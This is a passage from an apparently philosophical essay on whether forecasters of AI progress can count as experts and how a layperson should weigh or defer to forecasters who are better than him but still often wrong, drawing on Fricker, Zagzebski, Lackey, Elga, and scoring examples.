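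The scores do support a narrower complaint, that most groups underestimated technical progress between 2022 and 2026, sometimes by years. Because their errors ran in the same direction, averaging their forecasts couldn't remove them. But this was a single period in which progress sped up, which makes cautious forecasters look worse than excitable ones, whatever their skill. If progress had stalled in 2024, the superforecasters would probably have scored best and company leaders worst. The few dozen questions all cover the same four years, so they may amount to a much smaller sample than their number suggests.

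In the table, "none reported" means that the studies above give no such comparison.

| Forecasters and questions | Beat | Lost to, or failed to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in the 2022 tournament, all subjects | Educated public | No-change rule, trend rule |
| Median of the tournament's participants, all subjects | Individual participants; no-change rule (weak evidence) | Trend rule |
| Superforecasters, four AI outcomes | None reported | Domain experts |
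| Domain experts, four AI outcomes | Superforecasters | None reported |
| Epoch AI's survey, two benchmarks in 2025 | No-change rule | None reported |
| Metaculus forecasters, yes/no AI questions | Always saying 50% | None reported |
| AI experts, in Todd's ranking | Superforecasters, public | Company leaders, loosely interpreted |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified to mid-2025 | None reported | No-change rule |
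| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, political claims | None reported | No-change rule, on most claims |
| AI systems, general questions | Public | Professional forecasters; the market price, for most entries |

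## Whether there can be experts where no one is reliable

People can look at the same forecasting scores and disagree about whether AI forecasting has any experts. A sceptic might argue:

1. An expert on a subject must be competent by some fixed standard.
2. No forecaster of AI meets that standard.
3. So nobody is an expert on the future of AI.

A defender of the forecasters might argue:

1. Anyone who is markedly better at a subject than most people is an expert on it.
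2. Some forecasters of AI are markedly better at it than most people.
3. So some people are experts on the future of AI.

Each conclusion follows from its premises. Unless the two sides mean different things by "expert", at least one of the four premises is false.

Whether the sceptic is right that no forecaster meets the standard for expertise depends on the standard. Metaculus forecasters did better on yes/no questions about AI than someone who always says 50%, and the people in Epoch AI's survey easily beat a rule that predicts no change on two benchmarks. Nobody has yet run a fair test against a rule that extends past trends. Forecasts about the 2040s can't be scored yet, so a sceptic can say only that nobody has shown the ability to make good ones.

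The claim that no one is reliable is about individuals, but the studies mostly report on groups. If 99 people each answer 12 of 100 questions correctly and one person answers 80 correctly, the group's average is still below 13. Identifying that person requires a long track record for each individual, and few forecasters of AI have one.

The defender has some evidence that certain forecasters are better than most people, since AI experts forecast AI better than the public did in Todd's comparison. But a better result shows greater competence only if luck doesn't explain it.

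### A coin in a misinformed crowd

As stated, the defender's first premise counts too many people as experts. Suppose a popular myth misleads most people about a hundred yes/no questions, so they get only thirty right. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will get about fifty right. She is far ahead of most people and will stay ahead as long as they believe the myth, but she is obviously not an expert. Similarly, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which beats the 0.32 scored by Tom, the forecaster who only reads the headlines.

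Coady can exclude the coin-tosser because he requires experts to have a store of accurate information, and she has none. So even his comparative definition includes a small fixed requirement, that a person's answers reflect some knowledge of the subject. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks of experts as advisers and requires less of them than Grundmann does, but she also sets a minimum. On her view, someone who is wholly unreliable, both on a subject's main questions and on the evidence about them, is not an expert however well she argues.

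Some forecasters of AI meet such a low minimum, so the sceptic needs a higher one, such as being right more often than wrong.

### Ptolemy, Newton and Gall

People readily call historical figures experts even when they were wrong about a great deal, which seems to count against a high standard for expertise. Goldman finds it plausible that the best eighth-century physician was a medical expert for his period, although he had many more false beliefs than an average physician today. Grundmann says the same of Ptolemy as an astronomer, and most people would add Copernicus and Newton. Yet Grundmann is surely right that the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert on personality, and it isn't obvious what disqualified him if false beliefs didn't disqualify the others.

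How well Ptolemy, Newton and Gall could answer the questions people brought to them is a better test of their expertise than how much of their theories was true. Ptolemy was wrong about the layout of the universe, but astronomers could use his tables to predict roughly where a planet would appear, and Newton's theory to predict it very accurately. Gall was right that different parts of the brain do different things, but his readings of skulls were no better than guesses.

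The eighth-century physician was an expert on broken bones, which he could probably set better than his neighbours could, and he had a better idea of which wounds would kill. But if he treated fevers by bleeding, his patients may have done worse than people who stayed at home, which would put him in much the same position as Gall on fevers. Goldman doesn't say what the physician was good at, but the example is persuasive only if we imagine that he was good at something.

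These cases help the defender less than they seem to. Ptolemy and Newton held false theories, but they gave good answers about the positions of planets. Their cases show that an expert can be wrong about the nature of a subject, but not that someone can be an expert while giving mostly wrong answers to the questions she is an expert on.

J. P. Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 are closer to what the defender needs. Finley forecast a tornado a hundred times and was right twenty-eight times. Tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all the cases he forecast, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as usual when he warned of one. A sceptic could reply that Finley was nearly always right when he forecast no tornado, but so was anyone else. He differed from other people in his ability to give those hundred warnings, most of which were wrong. It still seems natural to call him an expert on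 tornadoes.

Another possible difference between Gall and the rest is that the others' methods could improve. Astronomers kept comparing Ptolemy's tables with the sky and eventually replaced them with better ones, but studying skull shapes could never have produced a guide to personality, because the two are unrelated. There is a little evidence that forecasts of AI can improve. Sarma and colleagues report that in Steinhardt's experiment with benchmark forecasts, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the results more closely. The superforecasters, however, continued to underestimate progress.

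One better year is weak evidence, since people can improve for a while just by raising every forecast after a year of being too low. Even real potential to improve doesn't make someone an expert. A first-year medical student's methods will improve a great deal, but he shouldn't be allowed to operate yet. The possibility of improvement is a good reason to keep working on a subject, but whether someone is an expert now depends on what she can already do.

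### How much of a good score is luck

Suppose a hundred people guess the answers to ten yes/no questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Ten of them have exactly one wrong answer and one has none, so each person's chance of getting nine or more right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. The chance that all hundred people fall short is (1 − 11/1,024)^100, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right is about 66%.

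That person would have nine right answers where most people have about five, and a newspaper might ask for her views on the next ten questions. But her chance of repeating the result would still be about 1.1%. So the comparative conception has to be about a lasting ability. A good result is only evidence of that ability, and ten questions provide weak evidence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) makes the same point about prizes: if 200 forecasters answer ten questions, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill.

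MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how many questions it takes for skill to show. Suppose every event in a contest has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a rival always says 40% or 60%. The rival's score is worse by only 0.01 on average, but luck moves that gap up or down by about 0.1 on any single question. Luck averages out slowly, so the rival still has about a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over a hundred questions, and about a 2% chance over four hundred.

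MacKay had a personal reason to wonder about this. He won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002, ahead of a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds. He concluded that he had probably been lucky.

A large lead is much easier to establish than a small one. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by some amount, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most that amount divided by the square root of the number of questions. Marta's probabilities for her hundred AI questions differ from Tom's by about 0.18, so luck would typically produce a gap of at most 0.018. The actual gap was 0.093, more than five times as large. A hundred questions may be too few to identify the best forecaster in a strong field, but they are enough to show that Marta is better than Tom, provided the questions are independent.

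Treating the winner of a large contest as the best forecaster is riskier than comparing two people. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The typical error in their probabilities ranged from zero for the best forecaster to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the best never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones give more varied probabilities, and a few happen to err towards what occurs.

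The effect fades when even the best forecasters are fairly inaccurate. When Aldous ran the simulation with errors from 15 to 45 points, the winners tended to come from the more accurate part of the field, though less often from the very top than one might expect. So a victory may be better evidence of ability in a subject where nobody is very good. This gives the defender some support, but the simulation assumes that contestants make their errors independently. Aldous doubts this, since people judging the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, as most forecasters of AI did between 2022 and 2026. Someone who expected fast progress on everything, for no good reason, would have had an excellent record over those years, and it would have looked the same as the record of someone who understood why progress was fast.

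There is good evidence of lasting forecasting ability in subjects other than AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status in the second year. If luck alone had put them in the top 2%, only about one in fifty would have finished there again. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row over hundreds of questions. Some of this consistency may be due to the organisers putting them into elite teams, but it can hardly be chance.

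Nobody has published a comparable record for AI questions alone. The defender claims that some forecasters of AI are markedly better than most people. That is probably true, given how little most people know about the subject, but the evidence for it is weaker than the gaps between the scores suggest.

### One word with several meanings

Perhaps the sceptic and the defender do not really disagree. Goldman calls "expert" a fluid term and suggests that a fully absolute definition might be compatible with a comparative one. On this view, AI forecasting has experts in the defender's sense but not in the sceptic's.

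One way to check whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see what disagreement is left. Ines, for example, got thirty answers out of a hundred right, and the crowd got twelve. The sceptic and the defender agree on these scores. They may also agree that she is the best person to ask and that her answer will probably be wrong. If so, they disagree only about whether to call her an expert, which doesn't seem worth arguing about.

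But they may not agree on all of this. Whether any forecaster can beat a trend rule is a question of fact that no definition can settle. Calling someone an expert also has consequences. A court may hear opinions from a witness only if she is an expert, and a reader who sees "experts expect" in a headline will usually assume that those people tend to be right. If the defender calls Ines an expert and the reader takes the word in Grundmann's sense, the reader will trust her too much. If the sceptic says there are no experts, the reader may conclude that Ines's forecasts are no better than his own. In either case, figures on her accuracy would serve the reader better.

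So the dispute is partly verbal, and I think it is mostly verbal in a case like Ines's, where the scores are known. The factual part matters more for actual forecasters of AI, because most of their scores are missing.

### Dividing the domain

Another way to reconcile the two arguments is to say that they are about different questions. The future of AI, like eighth-century medicine, covers several subjects. Someone could be an expert on what AI systems will be able to do next year and have no idea how they will affect wages. The sceptic would then be right about long-range or social questions, and the defender about short-range technical ones.

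The results fit this to some extent. A year ahead, Epoch AI's respondents predicted one benchmark result almost exactly, and Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 held up better than his political ones. Forecasting skill also seems fairly narrow. *AIA Forecaster* notes that superforecasters in one domain are not necessarily superforecasters in others, and in Steinhardt's experiment the superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin.

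Dividing a domain after seeing the results can make lucky guessers look like experts, though. Suppose the hundred people who guess answer ten questions in each of ten subjects. In any one subject there is a 66% chance that somebody will get nine or more right, so six or seven of the ten subjects will seem to have an expert, though none does. Similarly, anyone who searches a mediocre forecaster's record for topics on which the forecaster did well will nearly always find some. To avoid this, somebody has to draw the boundaries before scoring the answers, and for a reason unrelated to who did well, such as a difference in the evidence that the questions call for.

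The division between technical and social questions passes this test reasonably well. Forecasting a benchmark requires knowing how training methods and computing power affect results, while forecasting employment requires knowing how firms hire and how quickly they adopt new tools. But expertise in a smaller domain is also less useful. A minister deciding whether to reform unemployment insurance will not get much help from an expert on next year's mathematics scores. Many people who ask about the future of AI want to know when it will match human workers and what will happen then, and the defender has the least evidence on those questions.

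### Knowing how AI works

Most of the people whom newspapers call AI experts build or study AI systems and have never claimed to be good forecasters. Goldman doesn't think economists' poor forecasts count against their other expertise, and he doubts that forecasting should have the central place in a theory of expertise. People can be experts about the past, the present, or timeless subjects such as the laws of physics. A machine-learning researcher who forecasts badly can therefore still be an expert on machine learning. *AIA Forecaster* says that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own area.

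The sceptic concluded only that nobody is an expert on AI's future, so the researcher can still be an expert on how AI works. But these are different kinds of expertise, so the defender can't cite her knowledge of how AI works as proof that she knows how it will develop.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge is not sharp, however. Eder and Brössel point out that a prediction, in the epistemologist's sense, is an anticipation of any unknown fact, whether future, present or past. A researcher who expects a change to the training data to make a model better at arithmetic is making a prediction, which she can test within weeks. If such predictions of hers were usually wrong, it would be hard to believe that she knew how the models work. So we should expect an expert on AI to be good at forecasting things that depend mainly on the systems themselves. But the date when AI will transform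 the economy depends on investment, regulation, wars, and discoveries that nobody has made yet. Goldman explains the economists' errors in a similar way.

### When the supposed experts disagree

There is another argument against experts on AI's future that doesn't depend on any scores. Some philosophers hold that widespread disagreement in a subject shows that it has no experts. Lackey sets out the argument, which builds on one that Sarah McGrath made about moral beliefs. Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this:

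1. An expert on a subject must know the answers to many of its main questions.
2. Nobody knows the answer to a question if someone equally likely to be right gives a different answer.
3. On most of the main questions about the future of AI, forecasters who are equally likely to be right give different answers.
4. So nobody is an expert on the future of AI.

The reason for the second premise is that a person has no grounds for preferring her own answer to that of someone just as likely to be right. It would be irrational for her to keep believing her own answer, and an irrational belief isn't knowledge.

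Forecasters of AI disagree. Some company leaders expect AGI within a few years, while the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Discussion doesn't always resolve such disagreements. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't converge on good predictions after discussing the risks, although the organisers had expected them to.

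The third premise, that the people who disagree are equally likely to be right, is less clear. When two forecasters have long records on similar questions and one record is much better, the forecaster with the better record is more likely to be right and need not give up her view just because the other rejects it. The premise is most plausible for long-range questions, where nobody has a record.

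Lackey offers two replies on behalf of experts. One uses Goldman's distinction between a subject's primary questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, and its secondary questions, which concern the evidence and arguments about the primary ones. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong still largely agree on which considerations matter. Likewise, forecasters who disagree about when AGI will come could agree on how fast benchmark scores have risen and on what the main arguments are. They would then be experts in Goldman's weak sense.

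This doesn't help the defender much. Grundmann remarks in a note that someone who knows only the literature of a field is, strictly speaking, an expert in a different and very specific domain. By this reasoning, a person who can explain every argument about the date of AGI is an expert on the arguments rather than on the date.

Lackey's other reply is that an expert may not need knowledge, as long as what she tells people is reliably true. She gives the example of a modest doctor who doubts her own diagnoses too much to believe them, though they are nearly always correct. If that is enough, disagreement can't rule out experts, because it limits how accurate forecasters can be on average but not how accurate the best one can be. Suppose ten forecasters each name a different period for every event. At most one of them can be right each time, so on average they are right at most one time in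 ten. But the same forecaster could be right every time.

The reply works only if some forecaster is reliable, and the sceptic denies that any forecaster of AI is. It does show that disagreement alone can't establish the sceptic's case, which also requires evidence about how accurate each forecaster is.

The argument also applies better to people who state flat beliefs than to people who state probabilities. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance doesn't claim to know whether it will arrive by then. If an equally good forecaster says 70%, she has a reason to revise her number, but she needn't conclude that she has nothing to contribute. MacKay notes that under a score like Brier's, where lower is better, the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasters do on average. Here the average forecast is 45%, which scores 0.30 if AGI arrives by 2030, while the two forecasters'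 own scores average 0.37. If it doesn't arrive by then, the figures are 0.20 and 0.27.

Disagreement is a bigger obstacle to identifying experts. Lackey cites McGrath's remark that this is easiest when there is an independent check on who is getting things right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a domain where only experts can recognise other experts a "cognitive island". It has no test that outsiders can use, and no link to another domain that has one. Outsiders can't assess particle physics directly, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on the physicists. Nguyen thinks that morality and art may have no such link. He adds that people often accuse whole fields, such as wine tasting and modern art, of fraud when outsiders can't tell good work from bad.

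Anyone can soon check forecasts of next month's AI releases, but no one can check forecasts of the 2040s until that decade arrives. Short-range accuracy would be the obvious evidence to use in the meantime, but in the 2022 tournament it was not associated with any particular view about long-range risks. Perhaps one of the people now disagreeing about the 2040s can forecast them reliably, but a listener who needs to make a decision this year has no good way to find out which one.

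## Whom a layperson should believe: accounts of deference

A listener who can't tell which forecaster is reliable may still know that one of them forecasts better than he does. Suppose Tom consults Ines about the future of AI, knowing that she gets thirty out of a hundred questions right and that he, like most people, gets about twelve. Ines predicts the period in which the next event will happen, and Tom has to decide what to do with her answer.

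He could rank her above other people, expecting her to be right more often than they are. He could also adopt her answer as his best guess, so that he would name her period if he had to name one. Or he could believe her answer outright and treat the question as settled. Ines has to meet a much higher standard to be believed than to be ranked above others, and philosophers who write about deference don't always say which of these they mean.

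### Better placed, and well placed

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, looks back on an account of deference that she published in 2006. That account required a speaker to be better placed than the hearer to judge the matter, and so well placed that the speaker's judgment would very likely be knowledge. This is like the combined conception of expertise, except that it compares the speaker with one hearer instead of with most people. Ines is better placed than Tom, but she is wrong seventy times in a hundred, so she is unlikely to know the answer and, on this account, Tom should not take her word.

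Fricker distinguishes weak deference, which is accepting what someone says when one had no firm opinion, from strong deference, which is giup up a firm opinion for someone else's. Weak deference requires evidence that the speaker is an expert on the topic, and strong deference requires evidence that she is more expert than oneself. Ines meets the condition for strong deference. If that condition were enough, Tom would have to accept her answer if he already had a firm opinion, but not if he had none, which can't be right. The speaker must therefore be well placed in both cases. Ines's record does give Tom a reason to drop a firm opinion of his own, but not to adopt hers.

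Tom may still have to act when no forecaster is good enough to believe. Fricker's account allows for this because she separates believing something from relying on it. Someone running from a predator may cross a rickety bridge without evidence that it will hold, if staying put means certain death. She thinks such reliance can be reasonable when there is no better practical alternative. Tom could likewise act on Ines's answer without believing it.

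Rachel Fraser and Stephen Schiffer objected to Fricker that the runner relies only on the bridge having some chance of holding. Fricker replied that he relies on it actually holding, since nothing less will save him, and that this differs from placing a bet. Tom is often in a better position than the runner, because a company that expects an event in one of ten periods can prepare a little for several of them. That is more like betting on Ines than relying on her.

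Fricker's account also requires Tom to have evidence that the speaker is well placed. Levy doubts that laypeople can use such evidence well enough to choose between two apparent experts. He discusses five signs that Goldman proposed: skill in argument, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, freedom from bias, and a good track record. Agreement, for example, counts only if the experts reached their views independently enough, and Levy argues that judging this takes knowledge of the field. Forecasting is a partial exception, since Tom can compare two Brier scores without knowing how a language model works, if somebody has scored the forecasts.

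### Doing better than on one's own

Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) sets a much easier test, adapted from Joseph Raz, who was writing mainly about political authority. Raz's "normal justification thesis", as quoted in Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, is that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following the first's directives than by acting on those reasons directly.

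Zagzebski's version is about beliefs instead of directives. Ines's belief has authority for Tom if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to work it out himself. In an alternative version, he must judge that the belief he gets this way is more likely to survive his conscientious reflection than one he works out himself.

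Neither version sets a bar, and Ines easily passes the first. Raz's argument for following someone like her, which Lackey calls the Track Record Argument, goes as follows:

1. Tom is wrong more often than Ines, and he has no other relevant information.
2. Suppose he makes up his own mind first, then gives some extra weight to her answer when they differ. Sometimes his own answer will still win.
3. When he ends up with her answer, he makes mistakes at her rate. When he keeps his own, he makes them at his own, higher rate.
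4. So he does best by taking her answer every time.

Zagzebski supports this with studies comparing people and rats. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The argument shows that Tom should prefer Ines's answers to his own as guesses, since he will get thirty right instead of twelve. But Zagzebski's conclusion is about belief, and if Tom believes all hundred answers, he will believe seventy falsehoods. A defender of Zagzebski could reply that Ines, if she is sensible, gives her chosen period only a 30% chance, so adopting her belief means adopting that 30%. That is a fair reply about Ines, but it doesn't help with Marta, because events she gives a 70% chance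 happen only 40% of the time.

### What the comparison leaves out

Zagzebski's test has a deeper problem, which is that it compares believing the authority only with working the matter out oneself:

1. Someone is an authority for Tom if he would do better by believing her than by relying on his own judgment.
2. Tom usually has other options, such as following a simple rule, going by the base rate, or suspending judgment.
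3. Someone can be a better guide than Tom's own judgment and a worse guide than any of these.
4. So passing the test doesn't show that Tom should believe her.

Marta's hundred yes/no questions can illustrate premise 3. She originally beat Tom on them but lost to the base rate. Now suppose excitement about AI raises everyone's forecasts. Most people, including Tom, give every event an 80% chance. Marta still sorts the questions as well as before, but she says 90% where she used to say 70%, and 60% where she used to say 40%. The same twenty of the hundred events happen.

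| Source of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Tom and most other people, always saying 80% | 0.52 |
| Marta, saying 90% or 60% | 0.383 |
| Suspending judgment, by always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| The rule "no change", by always saying 0% | 0.20 |
| The base rate, by always saying 20% | 0.16 |

Marta is now a much worse forecaster, but her lead over Tom has grown from 0.093 to 0.137. She passes Zagzebski's test by a wider margin than before, but Tom would do better to rely on neither her forecasts nor his own.

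One reply is that a simple rule can be an authority too. According to a review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in her sense. The base rate could then be an authority for Tom, and a better one than Marta. But he would then have two conflicting authorities, and Zagzebski's test only compares each of them with him. To choose between them, he has to ask which source is best, and Marta's lead over him doesn't matter to that question.

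Zagzebski's study of the lights supports this. The rats followed a simple rule, not an expert, and predicted the more common outcome every time. For Marta's questions, that rule means always answering no, which is right more often than even her original forecasts were.

Another reply is that working a matter out for oneself includes looking up the base rate. A conscientious person uses the best methods he has, so if Tom knows about base rates, Marta fails the test as it stands. This seems a reasonable reading of Zagzebski, but it makes Marta's authority depend on what Tom knows. If he has never heard of base rates, he can conscientiously judge that she is his best guide. He is not to blame for believing her, but he is still badly informed.

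Neither reply deals with suspending judgment, which isn't a source and so can't be an authority. Zagzebski's test mentions two aims, forming true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If Tom believes Ines on all hundred questions, he gains thirty true beliefs and seventy false ones. If he suspends judgment, he gains neither. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, he should suspend judgment whenever his source is right less than half the time. If a false belief is four times as bad, he should suspend judgment unless the source is right more than 80% of the time.

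If Tom can suspend judgment, the test does include a fixed threshold. Its height depends on how much he minds being wrong, not on how badly he forecasts. This gives a threshold like Grundmann's without first assuming that experts are people to defer to.

Raz's original test is less exposed to the problem, because people often can't suspend action as they can suspend belief. Drivers, for example, have to use one side of the road, and an official who picks the left at random gives them a good reason to drive there, since everyone else will. Keren uses the driving rule to show how authority over belief differs from authority over action. A command can create a new reason, but an authority on a subject can only pass on good reasons she already has. If Ines picked her periods at random, her choice would give Tom no good reason to expect the event in the period she picked. Tom would also do better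 to believe a rival forecaster with a better record, whereas drivers gain nothing by following a wiser official whom nobody else obeys.

Lackey makes a related objection to the Track Record Argument. Even if following an authority beats relying on oneself, a mixed policy might beat both, such as following the authority except when one is certain that she is wrong. But that policy helps people who are certain only when they should be, and Tom, who gave everything an 80% chance, may not be one of them. Lackey also suggests following the authority except when one knows that she is wrong. That can't do worse than always following her, since nobody can know something false, but people can't always tell when they know something.

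### Setting one's own reasons aside

Raz and Zagzebski also hold that an authority's word preempts a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises this as a "Hobbesian approach". In its statement of the view, when people realise that an authority believes something, the rational response is to adopt the belief and replace all their earlier reasons on the matter with the fact that the authority believes it. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may still be in a hurry or fear a ticket, but she doesn't weigh these things before she stops.

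In their workshop paper *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption and explain why it might be rational. Learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson a good reason to adopt the belief. It also gives him reason to think that the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than the layperson has. This "undercuts" his evidence, so he should no longer rely on it directly, much as someone who learns that a room has red lighting should no longer judge the colour of its walls by looking.

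Suppose Tom has read that a company is hiring quickly and concludes that it will release a model in the spring. Ines has read the same report and much else, and she predicts autumn. If she evaluates such reports better than he does, he has reason to stop trusting his own conclusion, whether or not she is good by any fixed standard. But her answer is probably wrong too, so it gives him only a weak reason to say autumn. Preemption would have Tom both set aside his own reasons and adopt her belief. Here he has good reason to do only the first, which leaves him with a guess and no belief.

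It may even be too much to ask Tom to drop his own reasons entirely. Undercutting is most convincing when the authority has considered everything Tom knows and handled it well. If Ines misses a great deal, she may also have missed something in the report that Tom noticed.

The usual objection to preemption concerns outrageous claims. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards his pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's other reasons, believing this claim seems rational. Zagzebski answers with the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the physician less than his own belief that this is too many pills, so he stops regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can see that the advice is outrageous only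 by comparing it with everything else he knows, which is the weighing that preemption forbids.

*Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople should not reject an expert's judgment merely because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true, but that preemptionists can still allow laypeople to reject some of them. Forecasts of AI give some support to the claim that outrageous judgments can be true. Anyone who dismissed every outrageous-sounding forecast in 2022 would have dismissed an early Olympiad gold medal for AI, which the superforecasters thought very unlikely.

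Disagreement between authorities is a more practical difficulty for someone interested in AI. Lackey asks what a person should do when two authorities contradict each other, if he is not allowed to weigh one against the other. A preemptionist can say that the two authorities cancel out and that he should suspend judgment. That answer is consistent, but if Tom applied it to the date of AGI, he would have no opinion, even if one forecaster had a much better record.

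### Weighing her word as evidence

Lackey rejects preemption altogether and treats experts as advisers, whose word is evidence that people should always weigh with whatever else they know. She models this on a trial, where the two sides often call competing experts and the jurors consider all the evidence. Jurors would have little left to do if they had to treat experts as authorities.

Ines's case is not a problem for this account. Her answer is modest evidence for the period she names, so Tom should lean towards that period if he knows nothing else, but he is not required to believe her. If the company has just announced a date in a different period, he should probably go by the announcement.

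The main argument against Lackey is that people who are bad at judging a subject are also bad at weighing evidence about it. Lackey herself describes a man who knows that he is poor at recognising sexism and that his colleague is excellent at it. He would do worse by mixing the colleague's verdict with his own unreliable views than by taking her word. Lackey replies that he needn't set his own views aside to avoid this, because he can treat the colleague's word as evidence strong enough to always outweigh them. He will then get the same answers as someone who preempts. This works if he knows how much weight her word deserves, which a layperson can roughly judge for a forecaster with a long record.

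Lackey thinks advisers are also easier to identify than authorities. Someone who can't tell which of two people is more reliable can still tell which explains the issues more clearly or listens better. Choosing a forecaster this way seems risky. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A fluent speaker with a vivid story about superintelligence could easily seem a better adviser than a hesitant one with better forecasting scores.

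Asking an adviser for her reasons is still useful. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is true, but Matilda can't answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert should be able to. Similarly, if a forecaster explains that she started from how often companies meet their announced dates, Tom learns about the base rate and can ask her why if she then departs far from it. Zagzebski's test gives him no occasion to ask, so he could follow Marta without ever learning about the alternative.

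### Full and partial deference

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes about probabilities instead of flat beliefs, so his account fits forecasters best. He begins with full deference. If his local weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so does he, and the same goes for any other claim about the weather. In symbols, his probability *P* for any such claim *H*, given that the adviser has the probabilities *P′*, is simply hers:

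*P*(*H* | adviser has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*)

This makes sense because he thinks that she has all his information and more, and that she responds to it well. But if he has been secretly seeding the clouds, she lacks a relevant fact, and he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew it. If she is dead drunk, she has plenty of information but isn't responding to it properly, so he should defer to her only partially, though he shouldn't ignore her.

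Marta's position is similar to the drunk forecaster's. She knows more than Tom, but her probabilities are far too high, so if he defers to her fully, he will adopt her errors.

But suppose Ines always gives her chosen period a 30% chance and is right 30% of the time. If Tom has no information that she lacks, he should also give that period 30%, and so defer fully to someone whose chosen period is usually wrong. Elga's formula doesn't require any particular level of accuracy. Someone who always states the base rate also fits it for a person with no other information, so fitting it can't be what makes Ines worth consulting.

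Elga thinks that full deference is rarely appropriate in practice. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He also thinks nobody should be certain of their ability to pick good advisers. For partial deference, he proposes that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before either of you worked the question out, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. He calls the adviser a peer if each of you is equally likely to be right, and a superior if she is more than 50% likely to be.

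Ines fits neither description. She and Tom can easily both be wrong. When they disagree, she is much more likely to be right than he is, but her chance of being right is still below 50%. The method still applies to her, provided Tom assigns some probability to periods that neither of them named.

The objection Elga takes most seriously is that his view makes people spineless. On any tricky question a person's peers hold a wide range of views, and if he gives them all equal weight, he will usually have to suspend judgment. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these matters, so she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

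Tom could misuse this reply. If he disagrees with a forecaster about chips, scaling and the economy, he might decide that she is wrong too often for her view on AGI to count. But Elga contrasts the abortion case with arithmetic, where a friend's record gives an independent reason to rate her highly. If the forecaster has beaten Tom on questions that have since resolved, he has the same kind of reason to rate her highly, and his opinion of her other views shouldn't override it. On long-range questions he has no such record to go on, so under this reply each side can go on discounting the other.

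Elga also says he has no substantive answer to the question of how good a given adviser is, which he calls huge and domain-specific. For a layperson, that question is half the problem of deciding whom to believe.

### Three responses to one forecaster

The accounts agree that Tom should rank Ines above most people. They also broadly agree that her answer can be his best guess, depending on what other sources he has. In Marta's case a better guide was available, and he should have used it. Being better than other people is therefore enough to rank a forecaster above them, but adopting her answer as a best guess also requires that she be better than every other available source. Comparing sources is not enough to justify believing her outright, because even the best one available may usually be wrong.

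The table applies each account to Ines, assuming that Tom knows of no rule that does better than her. Some entries are inferences from what the philosophers say, because they don't sort their own verdicts this way.

| Account | Rank her above most people? | Adopt her answer as a best guess? | Believe it outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fricker | Yes | Yes, to act on if there is no better alternative | No, because she is not well enough placed |
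| Raz and Zagzebski, as stated | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Ines believes it outright herself |
| Raz and Zagzebski, with other options added | Yes | Yes | No, because suspending judgment is better |
| Constantin and Grundmann | Yes | Yes, in place of his own guess | No, because she falls below Grundmann's bar |
| Lackey | Yes | Yes, unless his other evidence outweighs it | No |
| Elga | Yes | Yes, unless he has information that she lacks | No, he should give it a probability of about 30% |

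## How far to move towards a forecaster who is better than you but still poor

How far Tom should move towards a better forecaster depends on the kind of question, how often each of them is wrong, and his prior, meaning the probabilities he would give before hearing anyone's opinion. Invented cases make the effect of each easier to see, because we can set the error rates ourselves.

### A yes-or-no question

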